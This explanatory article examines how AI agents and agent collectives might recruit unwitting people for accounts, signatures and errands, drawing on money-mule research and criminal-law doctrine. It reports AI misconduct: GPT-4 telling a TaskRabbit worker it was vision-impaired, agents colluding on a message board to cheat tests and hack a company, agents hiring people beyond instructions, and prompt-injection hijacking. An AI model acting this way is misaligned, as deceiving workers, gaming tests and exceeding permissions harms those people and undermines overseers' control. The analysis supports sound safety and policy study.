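# How AI agent collectives could use unwitting people for legal and physical reach

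## AI agents, agent collectives and what they lack

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. Companies run agents to answer customers, process documents and write software. Agents can also get people to do things for them by sending messages and, if someone has given them a way to pay, money.

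That last ability matters because software cannot do many ordinary things itself. A program cannot open a bank account or enter a lease in its own name, carry a parcel upstairs or draw on ten years' acquaintance with a neighbour, but a person can do any of this on its behalf. An intermediary is a person who supplies an account, a signature, a physical act or their good name to a project that someone or something else directs. People have long used intermediaries, most of whom know whom they are working for. The concern with AI agents is that a group of them might gain real legal and physical power by combining many small contributions from people who don't know what they are contributing to.

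### How an agent works

The usual definition turns on a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, count a system as an agent only if it plans a step, acts, observes the result and then goes round again. An agent with instructions to book a room for forty people might search for venues, write to one, read in the reply that the date has gone, and write to the next. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. (Chess engines and self-driving cars do have one, but each works in a single narrow field, while agents built on language models can turn to almost anything.)

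An agent's model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into clicks, commands and emails, and turns the results into text for the model's next step. An operator can also set the harness to require human approval before certain actions. What an agent can do in the world therefore depends largely on what somebody has connected to it. For example, it can buy things if it has a card number and hire people if it has access to a hiring site. Words like "plan" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues use them for outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them, and make no claim about understanding or intent.

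At the end of 2026, agents can write and run software, operate a computer much as an office worker does, and work on a problem for days. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, working as a group, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Agents' abilities remain uneven, and Reid and colleagues find them weakest at tasks where nobody can quickly check the result, such as legal work and long-range planning.

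### From single agents to collectives

Several agents form a collective once they divide work or pass information among themselves. Ten copies of a program working on unrelated tasks are not a collective, but they may become one if they can all read and write files in the same folder.

The Navier–Stokes agents were a collective by design. OpenAI's researchers sorted them into groups whose members could message each other, gave different groups different versions of the problem, and moved agents over from less promising work. The researchers occasionally carried the most useful results from one group to another. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on that one problem.

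Collectives can also form without anyone setting them up. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on their tests, by the count of Redwood Research's Greenblatt (2026). Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that agents with quite different assignments followed the notes they found on the board and dropped their own tasks for the group's. Sunehag concludes that agents should leave authority over commitments and priorities with their users. Sunehag also gives a reason not to assume that more agents are always better. Finding partners and settling roles takes effort, so a collective may need more total work than a single system with the same resources.

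Agent collectives are also held together differently from firms. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that divide labour and fall into routines through shared text, protocols and memory, whereas human organisations rely on motivation, identity and trust.

Control of a collective depends largely on who can give orders to all of its agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet, where agents meet with no common authority. Somebody can shut down the whole system when one organisation governs it, but there may be nobody who can do so on the open internet.

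### Delegation, to agents and to people

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on management research to describe what delegation involves. The delegator splits a job into parts, hands over authority to act and responsibility for the result, and makes its intent clear. A person can delegate to an agent, an agent to another agent, or an agent to a person. Delegation between agents may be hierarchical, with a lead agent instructing sub-agents, or take place among peers.

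Software already delegates work to people. Ride-hailing apps assign trips to drivers, set their targets and measure their performance. The drivers, though, know which company they are driving for and what a trip is.

Delegation becomes riskier as the chain gets longer. Management scholars use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without weighing them. Tomašev and colleagues worry about chains in which agent A instructs B and B instructs C, each passing along a request that looks harmless by itself, so that no one examines the harmful purpose it can serve. They are writing about AI agents, but a person at the end of the chain who has agreed to collect an envelope at four o'clock is no better placed to see that purpose, and sometimes takes on legal exposure along with the task.

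### What software has to get from people

The gaps in an agent's reach come down to accounts, signatures, bodies and trust.

To open a bank account on a phone, a person typically photographs a passport and then their own face, and the bank matches the two to a real individual. An AI agent cannot pass this know-your-customer check as itself, but it can run an account that somebody else has opened about as easily as the holder can. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because a program can create a wallet without anyone's approval, though converting the balance into ordinary money usually means going through a business that checks identities.

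A landlord wants a tenant whom a court can order to pay the rent. An AI agent can put a name on a lease, but it is not a legal person. If the lease binds anyone, it binds whoever runs the agent or whoever's name it used.

The need for a body is the most obvious of the four. An agent can order a parcel, pay for it and track it to the post office, but a person has to show identification and collect it.

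Trust is harder to define. A householder going on holiday leaves the spare key with a neighbour of ten years rather than a well-spoken stranger, because the neighbour has a record of being reliable. Agents can write very persuasive messages, which helps to some extent, but such a record takes years to build and belongs to a particular person. An agent in a hurry would have to rely on someone else's record, for instance by getting the neighbour to vouch for someone.

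### Where the bad intent comes from

An agent with a cooperative owner lacks much less than all this suggests, because it can use the owner's account and name, and the owner can fetch the parcel. The agent needs outsiders when the owner wants to stay hidden or doesn't know what the agent is doing, so it matters whose intent is behind the task. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studies RentAHuman, a website through which software can hire people. It distinguishes three sources of bad intent and grades the evidence for each.

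One is a human operator who uses agents to automate abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar observed this directly in postings, submitted through the site's programming interface, for workers to create accounts for use in fraud. Such an operator already has a body and a legal name, but hires other people to avoid using their own.

Another is an agent that exceeds its instructions. Mehta and Deshkumar call their evidence for this partial. An account named after a coding assistant posted small software and design jobs for humans in bursts that suggest automation, but they could not rule out that a person was behind it. Even if no person was, the jobs were ordinary, so the case would show that an agent hired people without permission, not that it had an ulterior purpose. Better evidence that agents can go far beyond what anyone asked of them came later in the year, from the July message board. *Brief independent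 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents used the board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, though attacking computers is quite different from hiring people.

The remaining source is an outsider who hijacks somebody else's agent through text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so it can mistake a sentence that an attacker planted in the page for an instruction. Mehta and Deshkumar found no example in their data and call this case theoretical, but they point out that any agent with access to a hiring site is vulnerable if its defences fail. The intent is again human, but tracing the agent leads to its owner, who did nothing wrong.

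The distinction matters because a remedy for one source may do nothing about another. Mehta and Deshkumar propose, among other measures, that agents should need a human's explicit approval before they hire anyone for high-risk types of task. This would catch an agent acting beyond its instructions, and probably a hijacked one, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster running their own agents, who would approve the hire.

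### The TaskRabbit test

Much of the worry about agents hiring people goes back to one experiment. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. One test involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model messaged a worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

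Vice reported in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* that the model got the worker hired by claiming to be vision-impaired. The transcript in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* is much less dramatic.

The opening prompt told the model to hire a human to get an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The researchers supplied a TaskRabbit login, a phone number, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. The model had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it and described the screen to it. The model wrote the job listing and chose a worker, who set up the account within about 15 minutes.

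Logging in to the new account brought up another CAPTCHA. The model generated a plan to hand the puzzle to another instance of itself, but a researcher replaced the plan with reasoning that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle. A second then appeared, and the question about robots came up for the first time, nearly an hour after the first message. The lie therefore played no part in getting the worker hired. At most it kept an existing arrangement going for one more puzzle, which didn't help because the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the model had left a five-star review and a 10% tip. The researcher then ended the test.

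The popular story is still partly right. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how much of the work humans did, but stresses that the model itself chose the vision-impairment excuse. The transcript supports this account, although the false name had already presented the model as a person. The paper also concludes that GPT-4 was fully capable of getting humans to do things for it, which seems too strong given one worker, one excuse and a researcher at the keyboard. The Alignment Research Center itself found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. The center had let humans help the model past small obstacles so that it could study abilities just beyond those of the models of the day.

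Some of what the researchers did by hand in 2023 is now standard equipment. Agents operate browsers themselves, and many CAPTCHAs no longer stop them. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten families of CAPTCHA tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a high average success rate, and still made mistakes when it had to pick icons in order or rearrange a board. A CAPTCHA tests for a skill, and models keep acquiring skills. The bank's identity check and the landlord's demand for someone to sue are not tests of skill, and a more capable model is no closer to meeting them as itself. (It may well get better at faking its way past them, which is a separate problem.)

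Vice's word "unwitting" only loosely fits the TaskRabbit worker. The worker knew the job was to get someone past a test meant to block robots, suspected that the client was a robot, and went ahead after one reassuring answer.

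## What it means for an intermediary to be unwitting

Banks and police forces were classifying people by how much they knew long before software could hire anyone. They usually do this with money mules, people who receive the proceeds of crime in their accounts and pass them on. A transfer looks the same on a bank statement whether the account holder is a professional launderer or thinks they are helping a boyfriend, so investigators have to ask what the account holder understood.

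### Degrees of knowledge

*Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, defines three groups of mules. Unwitting mules do not know they are part of a larger criminal scheme, and generally believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind, for instance by opening more accounts after bank staff have warned them. Complicit mules know exactly what their role is, and some recruit others.

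Britain's Home Office uses the same three groups and adds a fourth, "unknowing" mules. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company Ipsos for the Home Office, defines them as people whose accounts criminals have gained access to without their knowledge, for example through identity theft. Unlike an unwitting mule, who acts but misunderstands the act, an unknowing mule does nothing. The FBI treats "unknowing" and "unwitting" as synonyms. *Public Service Alert Money Mules*, from FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US agency that insures bank deposits, uses "witting" for anyone whom criminals recruit without deception, which would include the complicit. Counts of "witting" mules from different agencies may therefore not be comparable.

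The FBI's unwitting mule is unaware of a criminal scheme, while the Home Office's is unaware of doing something illegal. Suppose a student knows that the money in her account came from a fraud but doesn't know that moving it is a crime. She is unwitting under the Home Office's wording but not under the FBI's. The FBI's wording is closer to how courts think, since they can accept ignorance of the facts as a defence but usually not ignorance of the law.

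People also move between the groups. According to IC3, witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones. Jeffreson and colleagues heard from former mules who had a gut feeling that something was wrong but ignored it because they trusted the recruiter or the job looked real. When doubts persisted, some recruiters used guilt and then threats, so a person could go from deceived to frightened without ever freely choosing to take part. One interviewee learned only after completing a transfer that the money had gone to a gang. Learning this afterward doesn't make the first transfer a knowing one, but a second would have been made knowingly.

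Even intermediaries themselves may not be able to say which group they were in. Kingston, Cooper and colleagues interviewed six former money mules for the organisation We Fight Fraud, and quote one who said that the red flags were there but he went ahead blindly anyway. They conclude that it is often hard to be sure how much a mule understands, partly because schools teach little about money laundering and recruiters are the first to explain the activity. These samples are small, and the people in them have good reason to play down what they knew, so they are better evidence that the categories are hard to separate than of how many people fall into each.

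### Not knowing the purpose and not knowing the employer

A worker hired by an AI agent may not know what the task is for, and may also not know that the client is a machine. Money mules seldom have that second kind of ignorance.

An intermediary may not know that the client is an AI agent, or may not know what the task is for, and either can occur without the other. The TaskRabbit worker who helped GPT-4 knew that the job was to get the client past a CAPTCHA, but not that the client was a program. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on how criminal law applies to agents that hire people, describes the reverse case. In February 2026, an agent on the hiring site RentAHuman advertised for someone to meet "my human David" outside Soho House in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Anyone who took the job had been told that the client was software, but had no way to check the purpose of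 the errand.

A worker's guilt depends much more on whether they know the purpose of the task than on whether they know the client is an AI agent. As Krook points out, a court can convict a worker even where it could never convict whoever gave the order, so a worker who knowingly helps with a burglary is no less guilty because an AI agent organised it. Equally, someone who honestly thinks they are delivering a soft drink doesn't become a criminal because the client turns out to be a program. A rule that agents must identify themselves as agents would therefore tell workers who the client is, but not what the task is for.

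Some people would refuse to work for an AI agent, and hiding that the client is one takes that choice away from them. Others would ask more questions or trust the answers less. A human organiser who is asked what a job is for can tell the truth or lie, but an agent at the far end of a chain of agents may have no record of the purpose, so its reply can match everything in its instructions and still mislead.

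### Three hard cases

The oldest standard example of an unwitting killer is the mother in *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their small daughter, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, and no one held the wife guilty, although she had delivered the poison. She had seen no warning sign, and nobody had paid her to overlook one, so her innocence is about as clear as it could be.

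Saunders had not planned to use his wife as an intermediary. He wanted to kill her, and when she gave the poisoned apple to their daughter, he let the child eat it rather than give himself away. Archer, who had helped him get the poison, escaped conviction as an accessory because he had joined a plot against the wife, not the daughter. This matters for AI agents that exceed their instructions, because a person who initiates one crime is not automatically liable for a different one.

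The killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, is harder to classify. On 13 February 2017, Siti Aisyah of Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong of Vietnam smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both women said that they believed they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show and that the men who hired them had already paid them to play similar tricks on strangers.

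Malaysian prosecutors charged the women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. They argued partly from airport footage that the women knew about the poison because they hurried off to wash their hands, though someone with oily hands from a prank would probably want to wash them too. In August 2018 the judge found enough evidence of a conspiracy between the women and four North Korean men to require the women to present a defence. The men had left the country on the day of the killing and never stood trial. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, the prosecutors withdrew the charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason. Doan pleaded guilty the next month to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means and went free in May.

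No court ever decided whether the two women were unwitting. The case shows that their story was plausible enough to survive two years of prosecution without anyone settling the point. It doesn't prove that someone can carry out an assassination without knowing it, though people often cite it as proof. It also shows that a person can be unwitting about the main crime and still do something wrong, since rubbing an unknown liquid on a stranger's face is wrong even when done for television.

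In the third case, which has no victim yet, a worker accepts £40 to collect an envelope from one stranger and leave it in a locker for another. The worker thinks this is a bit odd but doesn't ask about it. Under the FBI's definition, the worker is witting if the oddness is a warning sign. But people who do this kind of work get plenty of odd requests, and most are harmless. The worker may keep quiet out of politeness, because they need the £40, or because they prefer not to hear the answer.

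### Choosing not to know

The last of those motives is common enough that economists can produce it in the laboratory. Dana, Weber and Kuang ran the best-known experiment in 2007, and *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) describes it and a replication. Each chooser picked one of two payments for themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, and option B gave each $5. When choosers could see both people's payments, 74% gave up a dollar and took B.

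In a second version, choosers saw only their own payments. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both players. Choosers could click a button to find out which, at no charge, but about half never did. Among those whose interests conflicted with the partner's, the share choosing B fell to 37%. Everyone in that group who hadn't looked took the extra dollar, while three quarters of those who had looked chose B.

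Some people may have stayed ignorant simply to avoid the effort of clicking a button. Larson and Capra therefore had each chooser open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much work as finding out. They also made sure that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The results were similar, with 53% choosing ignorance and generous choices falling from 78% to 22%, but only half of the 54 students were choosers and the groups were tiny.

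The effect is smaller in a larger set of data, but it is still there. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations on this experiment. It found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points rarer than when people received the information outright, which is less than half of the fall in the 2007 experiment. Vu's summary of the work, *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, gives the two rates of generous choices as 55% and 39%.

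Vu also tested whether the ignorance was deliberate. People who chose to look at the information were 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously than people whom the experimenters had told. We wouldn't expect that difference if people skipped the information only because they were distracted or confused. Generous people were therefore more likely to look, which suggests that at least some of the people who didn't look wanted an excuse, though the result doesn't show how many.

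The choosers in these experiments were in a different position from a worker carrying an envelope. They knew there was an even chance of harming someone, and they could get a free and reliable answer with one click. A worker usually has much less reason to suspect harm and no such easy way to check, and asking may lose them the job or get them a lie. Workers may also have to worry about the police, which none of the choosers did. It still seems likely that some intermediaries who say they didn't know will have deliberately avoided finding out. If so, a platform that shows workers the relevant facts should do better than one that lets them click through to find out. It would not solve the problem, since 45% of fully informed choosers took the extra dollar anyway.

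### From ignorance to guilt

Most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. Someone who performs the act without the guilty mind is an innocent agent, and whoever directed them counts as the perpetrator rather than a helper. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Krook quotes, likened the innocent agent to a puppet. The category also includes young children (under ten, in England) and people with a defence of insanity, but usually the person is innocent because they didn't know what they were involved in.

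How much a person must know depends on the crime and on their part in it. Under English law, an accessory must know at least the essential facts that make up the offence. They don't have to know that those facts amount to an offence, so the student with the fraud money could be guilty without having heard of money laundering. The Examiner quotes an FBI official, Brian Turner, warning mules that they are punishable "even if you don't know you're committing a crime". The most charitable reading is that he means mules who know the facts but not the law. Taken literally, the warning would also cover people who have no idea that the money comes from crime, and the main US laundering offences do not cover them.

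Lawyers distinguish several states of mind between knowledge and innocence. A worker who thinks an envelope very likely holds stolen goods, and takes care not to look, is wilfully blind, which courts generally treat as equivalent to knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A worker who sees a real risk and unreasonably goes ahead is reckless, even if they do nothing to avoid learning the truth. A worker who fails to see a risk that a sensible person would have seen is negligent.

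The worker who found the job a bit odd is probably not wilfully blind under the American test, which requires a belief that something is highly probable. The same unease might be enough in Britain if the envelope held the proceeds of a crime, because the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies to people who know or suspect where property came from. "Witting" therefore has no fixed legal meaning, and a person the FBI would call witting may be guilty in one country but not in another.

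### When nobody has the guilty mind

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the person who arranged a crime is guilty of it, rather than the unwitting person who carried it out. If an AI agent arranged the crime, there may be no one to hold guilty, because an agent is not a legal person and a court can't find that it had a guilty mind. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms done by machines whose makers could neither predict nor control them, and Krook applies it to AI agents that hire people.

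In Krook's central example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The user is horrified, nobody at the company that developed the agent foresaw the scheme, and the workers thought they were doing ordinary administrative jobs. A crime has occurred, but none of the people involved had the intent required for it.

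Workers can easily be innocent in a harmful project when each does only a small part of it. Suppose one person hires a van, another finds out when a certain woman leaves work, and a third collects a spare key to her flat. They may be preparing a surprise party or a burglary, and none of them can tell which from their own errand.

Krook works through four more situations. In the first, the user intends the crime and has tricked the agent into ignoring its safeguards. The user is then guilty, and the developer can argue that it never intended that use of its product. In the second, nobody can identify the user, so the police can find only the worker, and Krook expects them to have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. In the third, several users each know only part of what their shared agent is doing, and each is generally responsible for the part they knew about. In the fourth,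 a user sets off a chain in which agents instruct other agents, possibly from several developers, before one of them hires a human. The user's instruction may then be too remote from the crime for anyone to show that the user intended or foresaw it.

Krook considers four parties (user, agent, developer and worker) in five scenarios, which makes 20 outcomes. He counts one as clear liability, ten as depending on the party's knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party escapes liability. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are the AI agent, which a court could not be expected to convict under present law. Another is the unknown user, who escapes because the police can't find them, a problem of detection that exists without AI.

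Criminal law has a gap when no human is guilty, which happens mainly when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. A fraudster who runs AI agents has a guilty mind, and so does an outsider who hijacks someone else's AI agent. In both cases, the law already treats the AI agent as that person's tool and the deceived worker as their "innocent agent".

The gap in liability may be even a little wider in English law than Krook suggests. If an agent commits a bigger crime of the same kind as the one its user wanted, Krook would hold the user liable for it if the user foresaw it as possible. That was the rule in *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *Jogee* (2016), so foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

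### Who should carry the risk

Krook wants new laws to close the gap, but does not want the agents prosecuted. A user could get around a penalty on one copy of an agent by opening a new chat, and a penalty on the whole model would also punish every copy that had done nothing wrong.

Krook proposes strict liability for developers whose products create risks to society at large, meaning they could be found guilty without proof of a guilty mind. The proposal is modeled on the law on chemical plants that pollute waterways. Krook also borrows an Australian idea that lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A developer that did hardly any testing could then count as reckless even if no single employee was.

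Users would commit a new offence if they knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards, and they would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under Britain's Animals Act 1971. The comparison is helpful but limited, because the Act makes keepers pay for damage but does not make them criminals.

Krook's proposal is harshest on workers, relative to what they can control. In the paper's introduction and conclusion, Krook calls for strict liability for them too, again for risks that are common knowledge. But the paper's discussion of workers supports a milder duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. In Krook's example, an agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, and the worker ought to check before agreeing. This is a reason to punish carelessness, but not to punish someone who was careful and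 still got fooled.

Strict liability can make sense for a chemical company, which knows that it handles chemicals and can pay for better valves, but a deceived worker doesn't know that there is anything to prevent. The threat of punishment could make people warier of all online work, but it can't help them avoid a bad job that looks like the others. It is also unclear what counts as common knowledge. In a 2024 poll that Jeffreson and colleagues report, only 18% of British adults recognised all three descriptions of money muling as illegal, even though money mules have been around for much longer than AI clients.

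Punishing people who were deceived would also deprive investigators of some of their best witnesses. Bank staff told Jeffreson and colleagues that unwitting mules tend to answer questions and hand over screenshots of their conversations with recruiters, while those who seem complicit don't respond. Professionals in the same study said people already hesitate to come forward because they can't tell whether the authorities will treat them as victims or offenders. When an anonymous user acts through a chain of agents, the worker's messages may be the only evidence.

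A warning letter is a gentler alternative for first offences. The UK government's *Money mule and financial exploitation action plan* (2024) cites reports that about 80% of US mules stop facilitating fraud after receiving one. Some would have stopped anyway, so the letters probably have less effect than the figure suggests, but it is consistent with the idea that many mules mainly lack information. The best argument against such leniency is that it is hard to prove what someone knew, and a rule that excuses ignorance rewards people who deliberately avoid finding out.

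Singapore has tried to answer that argument without imposing strict liability. In 2023 its parliament created two offences for people who launder money but can't be proved to have known it. A person is rash if they have some suspicion and proceed without checking, and can go to prison for up to five years. A person is negligent if they miss warning signs that an ordinary, reasonable person would have noticed, and the maximum is three years. Rashness covers much the same conduct as Britain's rule on suspicion, while negligence also covers people who suspected nothing.

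Two of the mules Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed show where negligence might begin. One, hired as a contractor, looked up how contractors get paid but never checked that the company was real. Another researched the company and found nothing wrong, because the recruiters had copied a legitimate firm's website. A Singaporean court might well find the first negligent, but the second did roughly what a reasonable person would do and would have a good defence. Under strict liability, both would be guilty. The negligence offence also requires warning signs that the person missed, and someone who does one ordinary errand in a well-divided project may never see any.

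## Bank accounts: what is known about money mules

Researchers know more about money mules than about other unwitting intermediaries because a bank transfer leaves a record at both ends, while an errand such as delivering an envelope leaves hardly any trace. They still can't say how many mules there are or what share of them act unwittingly.

### Why stolen money needs a mule

A thief who gets into someone's online bank account can't easily spend the money. The police can trace a transfer to an account in the thief's own name, and the bank can reverse it if the victim notices in time. A mule helps with both problems by receiving the money in an ordinary account and sending it on in a form that is hard to trace or undo, such as cash or a wire transfer. Some mules make the transfers themselves, while others hand over a card or a login and let the criminals run the account.

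*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a thief who uses a stolen password to send $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The victim then reports the theft. US rules limit a consumer's loss to $50 and most banks waive even that, so the bank refunds the victim and reverses the payment to the mule.

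| | Before the victim notices | After the bank reverses the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule loses exactly what the thief gains. In effect, the thief has robbed the mule and used the victim's account only to make the job look real. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

### Are mules the scarce resource?

Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves have plenty of passwords and are more likely to run short of mules. Part of their case is a neat piece of reasoning about banks. Suppose that anyone with a password could move money out of an account untraceably and for good. Customers could then rob their own banks by sending their savings to a secret second account, reporting a theft and collecting the refund. American banks promise such refunds and stay in business, so moving money out that way must be hard.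 (Strictly, this shows only that it is hard enough to keep the banks' losses bearable.)

Their paper also lists five thefts from small organisations, all reported by the journalist Brian Krebs. Banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen.

One network of infected computers, Torpig, collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handle a single transfer. At one transfer per mule, emptying all those accounts would take about 300,000 mules a year. Password sellers asked for 5% or less of the money in the account, a price nobody would accept if they could easily get the money out themselves.

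Some of this evidence is weak because it relies on asking prices, which don't show that anyone bought. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of anyone observing a completed sale. They also suggest that the bottleneck could be banks' fraud detection rather than a shortage of mules. The two explanations are hard to separate, because when a bank freezes an account after one transfer, thieves need a new mule for the next. If each account lasted for five transfers, they would need only a fifth as many mules.

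*Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), an earlier paper by the same two researchers that Kingston and colleagues quote, concludes that if passwords are plentiful and mules are scarce, a slight drop in stolen passwords won't reduce fraud, but making mules harder to recruit will. An AI agent that was extremely good at stealing passwords would face the same shortage of mules.

### Instant payments and cryptocurrency

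The scarcity argument covers only US consumer accounts, and it depends on banks being able to recall a payment. Many countries now have instant payments, which arrive within seconds and are much harder to recall. With these, a thief no longer needs a mule to make the payment final, but still needs an account in somebody else's name to receive it. Faster payments may also let more money pass through each mule's account before the bank freezes it.

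Instant payments also change who bears the loss. In the $9,000 example, the mule loses money because the bank reverses the first transfer. If the bank can't reverse it, the loss is more likely to stay with the victim or a bank. So the claim that thieves are really robbing their mules has probably held up less well than the claim that thieves need mules.

A cryptocurrency wallet needs no identity check, so someone who steals cryptocurrency needs no mule until they want ordinary money. Someone who steals from a bank account, however, usually has to get past an exchange's checks to convert the money into cryptocurrency. In the Home Office survey by Jeffreson and colleagues, 74% of the activities people described used their existing bank account and 16% used their existing cryptocurrency account, so recruiters seem to want both.

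*Recruiting money mules* (2025), a Dutch dissertation, concludes that mules remain crucial to online fraud. It also finds that some recruiters now ask for a person's identity card instead of a bank card, and use it to open accounts themselves. This suggests a revised scarcity argument, in which thieves are short of people who can pass an identity check, whatever kind of account the check opens. AI agents also lack people who can pass these checks.

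It is unclear whether mules are still as scarce as they were in 2011. A yearly international operation identified 4,031 mules in 2020 and 10,759 in 2023, according to figures that Kingston and colleagues take from Europol, the EU's police agency. The number may have risen because there were more mules or because the police looked harder.

### What mules told the Home Office

Jeffreson and colleagues were among the first researchers in Britain to question mules directly. Of the 208 people who completed their survey, 99 said that in the past five years they had moved money for someone else or let someone use their account or card. These 99 described 251 separate activities, 36% of which happened only once.

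In 80% of the activities, the request came from a friend, a relative or a romantic partner. Another 10% came from acquaintances, and the last 10% from people the respondent didn't know, some of whom a mutual contact had introduced. These figures are limited evidence that recruiters rely on existing relationships, for two reasons. First, the friends and partners include people whom the respondent knew only online, and who may not have been who they said they were. Second, the survey didn't establish that the money came from crime. Its question covered moving money that someone else had sent the respondent, whether for payment, as a favour or under pressure, and excluded debts and cases where the respondent was the one robbed. Someone who had passed on a friend's share of a holiday deposit could truthfully have said yes, and harmless favours like this would raise the share of requests from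 friends.

They would also help explain why 30% of the 99 said that nothing had happened as a result. Only 13% said a bank had closed their account, and 3% had faced arrest or a criminal charge.

The survey also compared the 99 with 109 people who said they might accept such an offer but hadn't done so. The 99 were more likely to have been under severe financial stress in the past five years (51% against 34%) and to have been victims of fraud (60% against 38%). The figures don't show which came first, and some people may have got into money trouble because of what they did with their accounts.

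Of the nine people interviewed, three were drawn in by answering job offers, four by helping a friend or colleague, and one by obeying an abusive partner. The ninth replied to a rapper he had followed for years on Snapchat, who passed him on to a recruiter.

Working in finance or law did not stop people from becoming mules. "Andrea" (all names are pseudonyms) was a legal adviser. A colleague told her he was having trouble with his bank, and she let him send £300,000 through her account in one transfer. She turned down his offer of payment because she saw the transfer as a favour. "Rachel", an accountant whose father was in hospital, lent her account to a former colleague who had lost his job.

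The fake jobs could involve real work. "Linda" translated articles for £10 an hour and received client payments of £50 to £60 in her own account, which she was supposed to forward to her manager after deducting 3%. She was reassured by the small sums, which seemed about right for the documents she was translating.

People tended to start having doubts when something didn't match what they had been told. "Josh" had taken a job distributing products, but he received only money and an instruction to wire it abroad. Rachel was at her bank about her father's care when staff noticed that the money hadn't come from her former colleague's account. Linda had been in her job for six days when she happened to fill in the study's survey and recognised herself in the questions.

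People often decided what to do after talking to someone outside the arrangement. Josh was filling in the transfer form at the post office when he asked his parents what they thought, and they told him to stop. Linda talked to her husband, and they looked for help. Citizens Advice and an employment advice service turned her away before the national fraud reporting line told her to call her bank and the police.

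Others had no chance to decide. Andrea learned that something was wrong when her bank froze her account and the police called. The rapper's follower, "Harry", got an email that said his bank was closing his account but gave no reason. The woman with the abusive partner could stop only by escaping to her mother's house.

Two of the women never heard from the recruiter again. One of them, "Claire", had made two or three transfers of about £15,000 each and kept £2,000 from every one. Police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that recruiters use a mule until the authorities notice, but in these two cases contact ended without the authorities noticing. The researchers didn't interview any recruiters, so they can't explain why contact ended.

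All these findings come from an unusual group. Ipsos surveyed only people who said they would consider, or had considered, at least one of three offers that amounted to money muling. It contacted 159 people for interviews and ended up with nine. It excluded anyone under 18, anyone still moving money and anyone facing prosecution, and it offered a £30 donation to charity instead of payment, which led 13 people to decline. None of the nine had known they were money muling. This is partly because of how Ipsos found them, since people who knowingly break the law have little reason to discuss it with government researchers in return for a charity donation. The study is therefore useful for understanding how unwitting mules experience their involvement, but it can't show how common they are.

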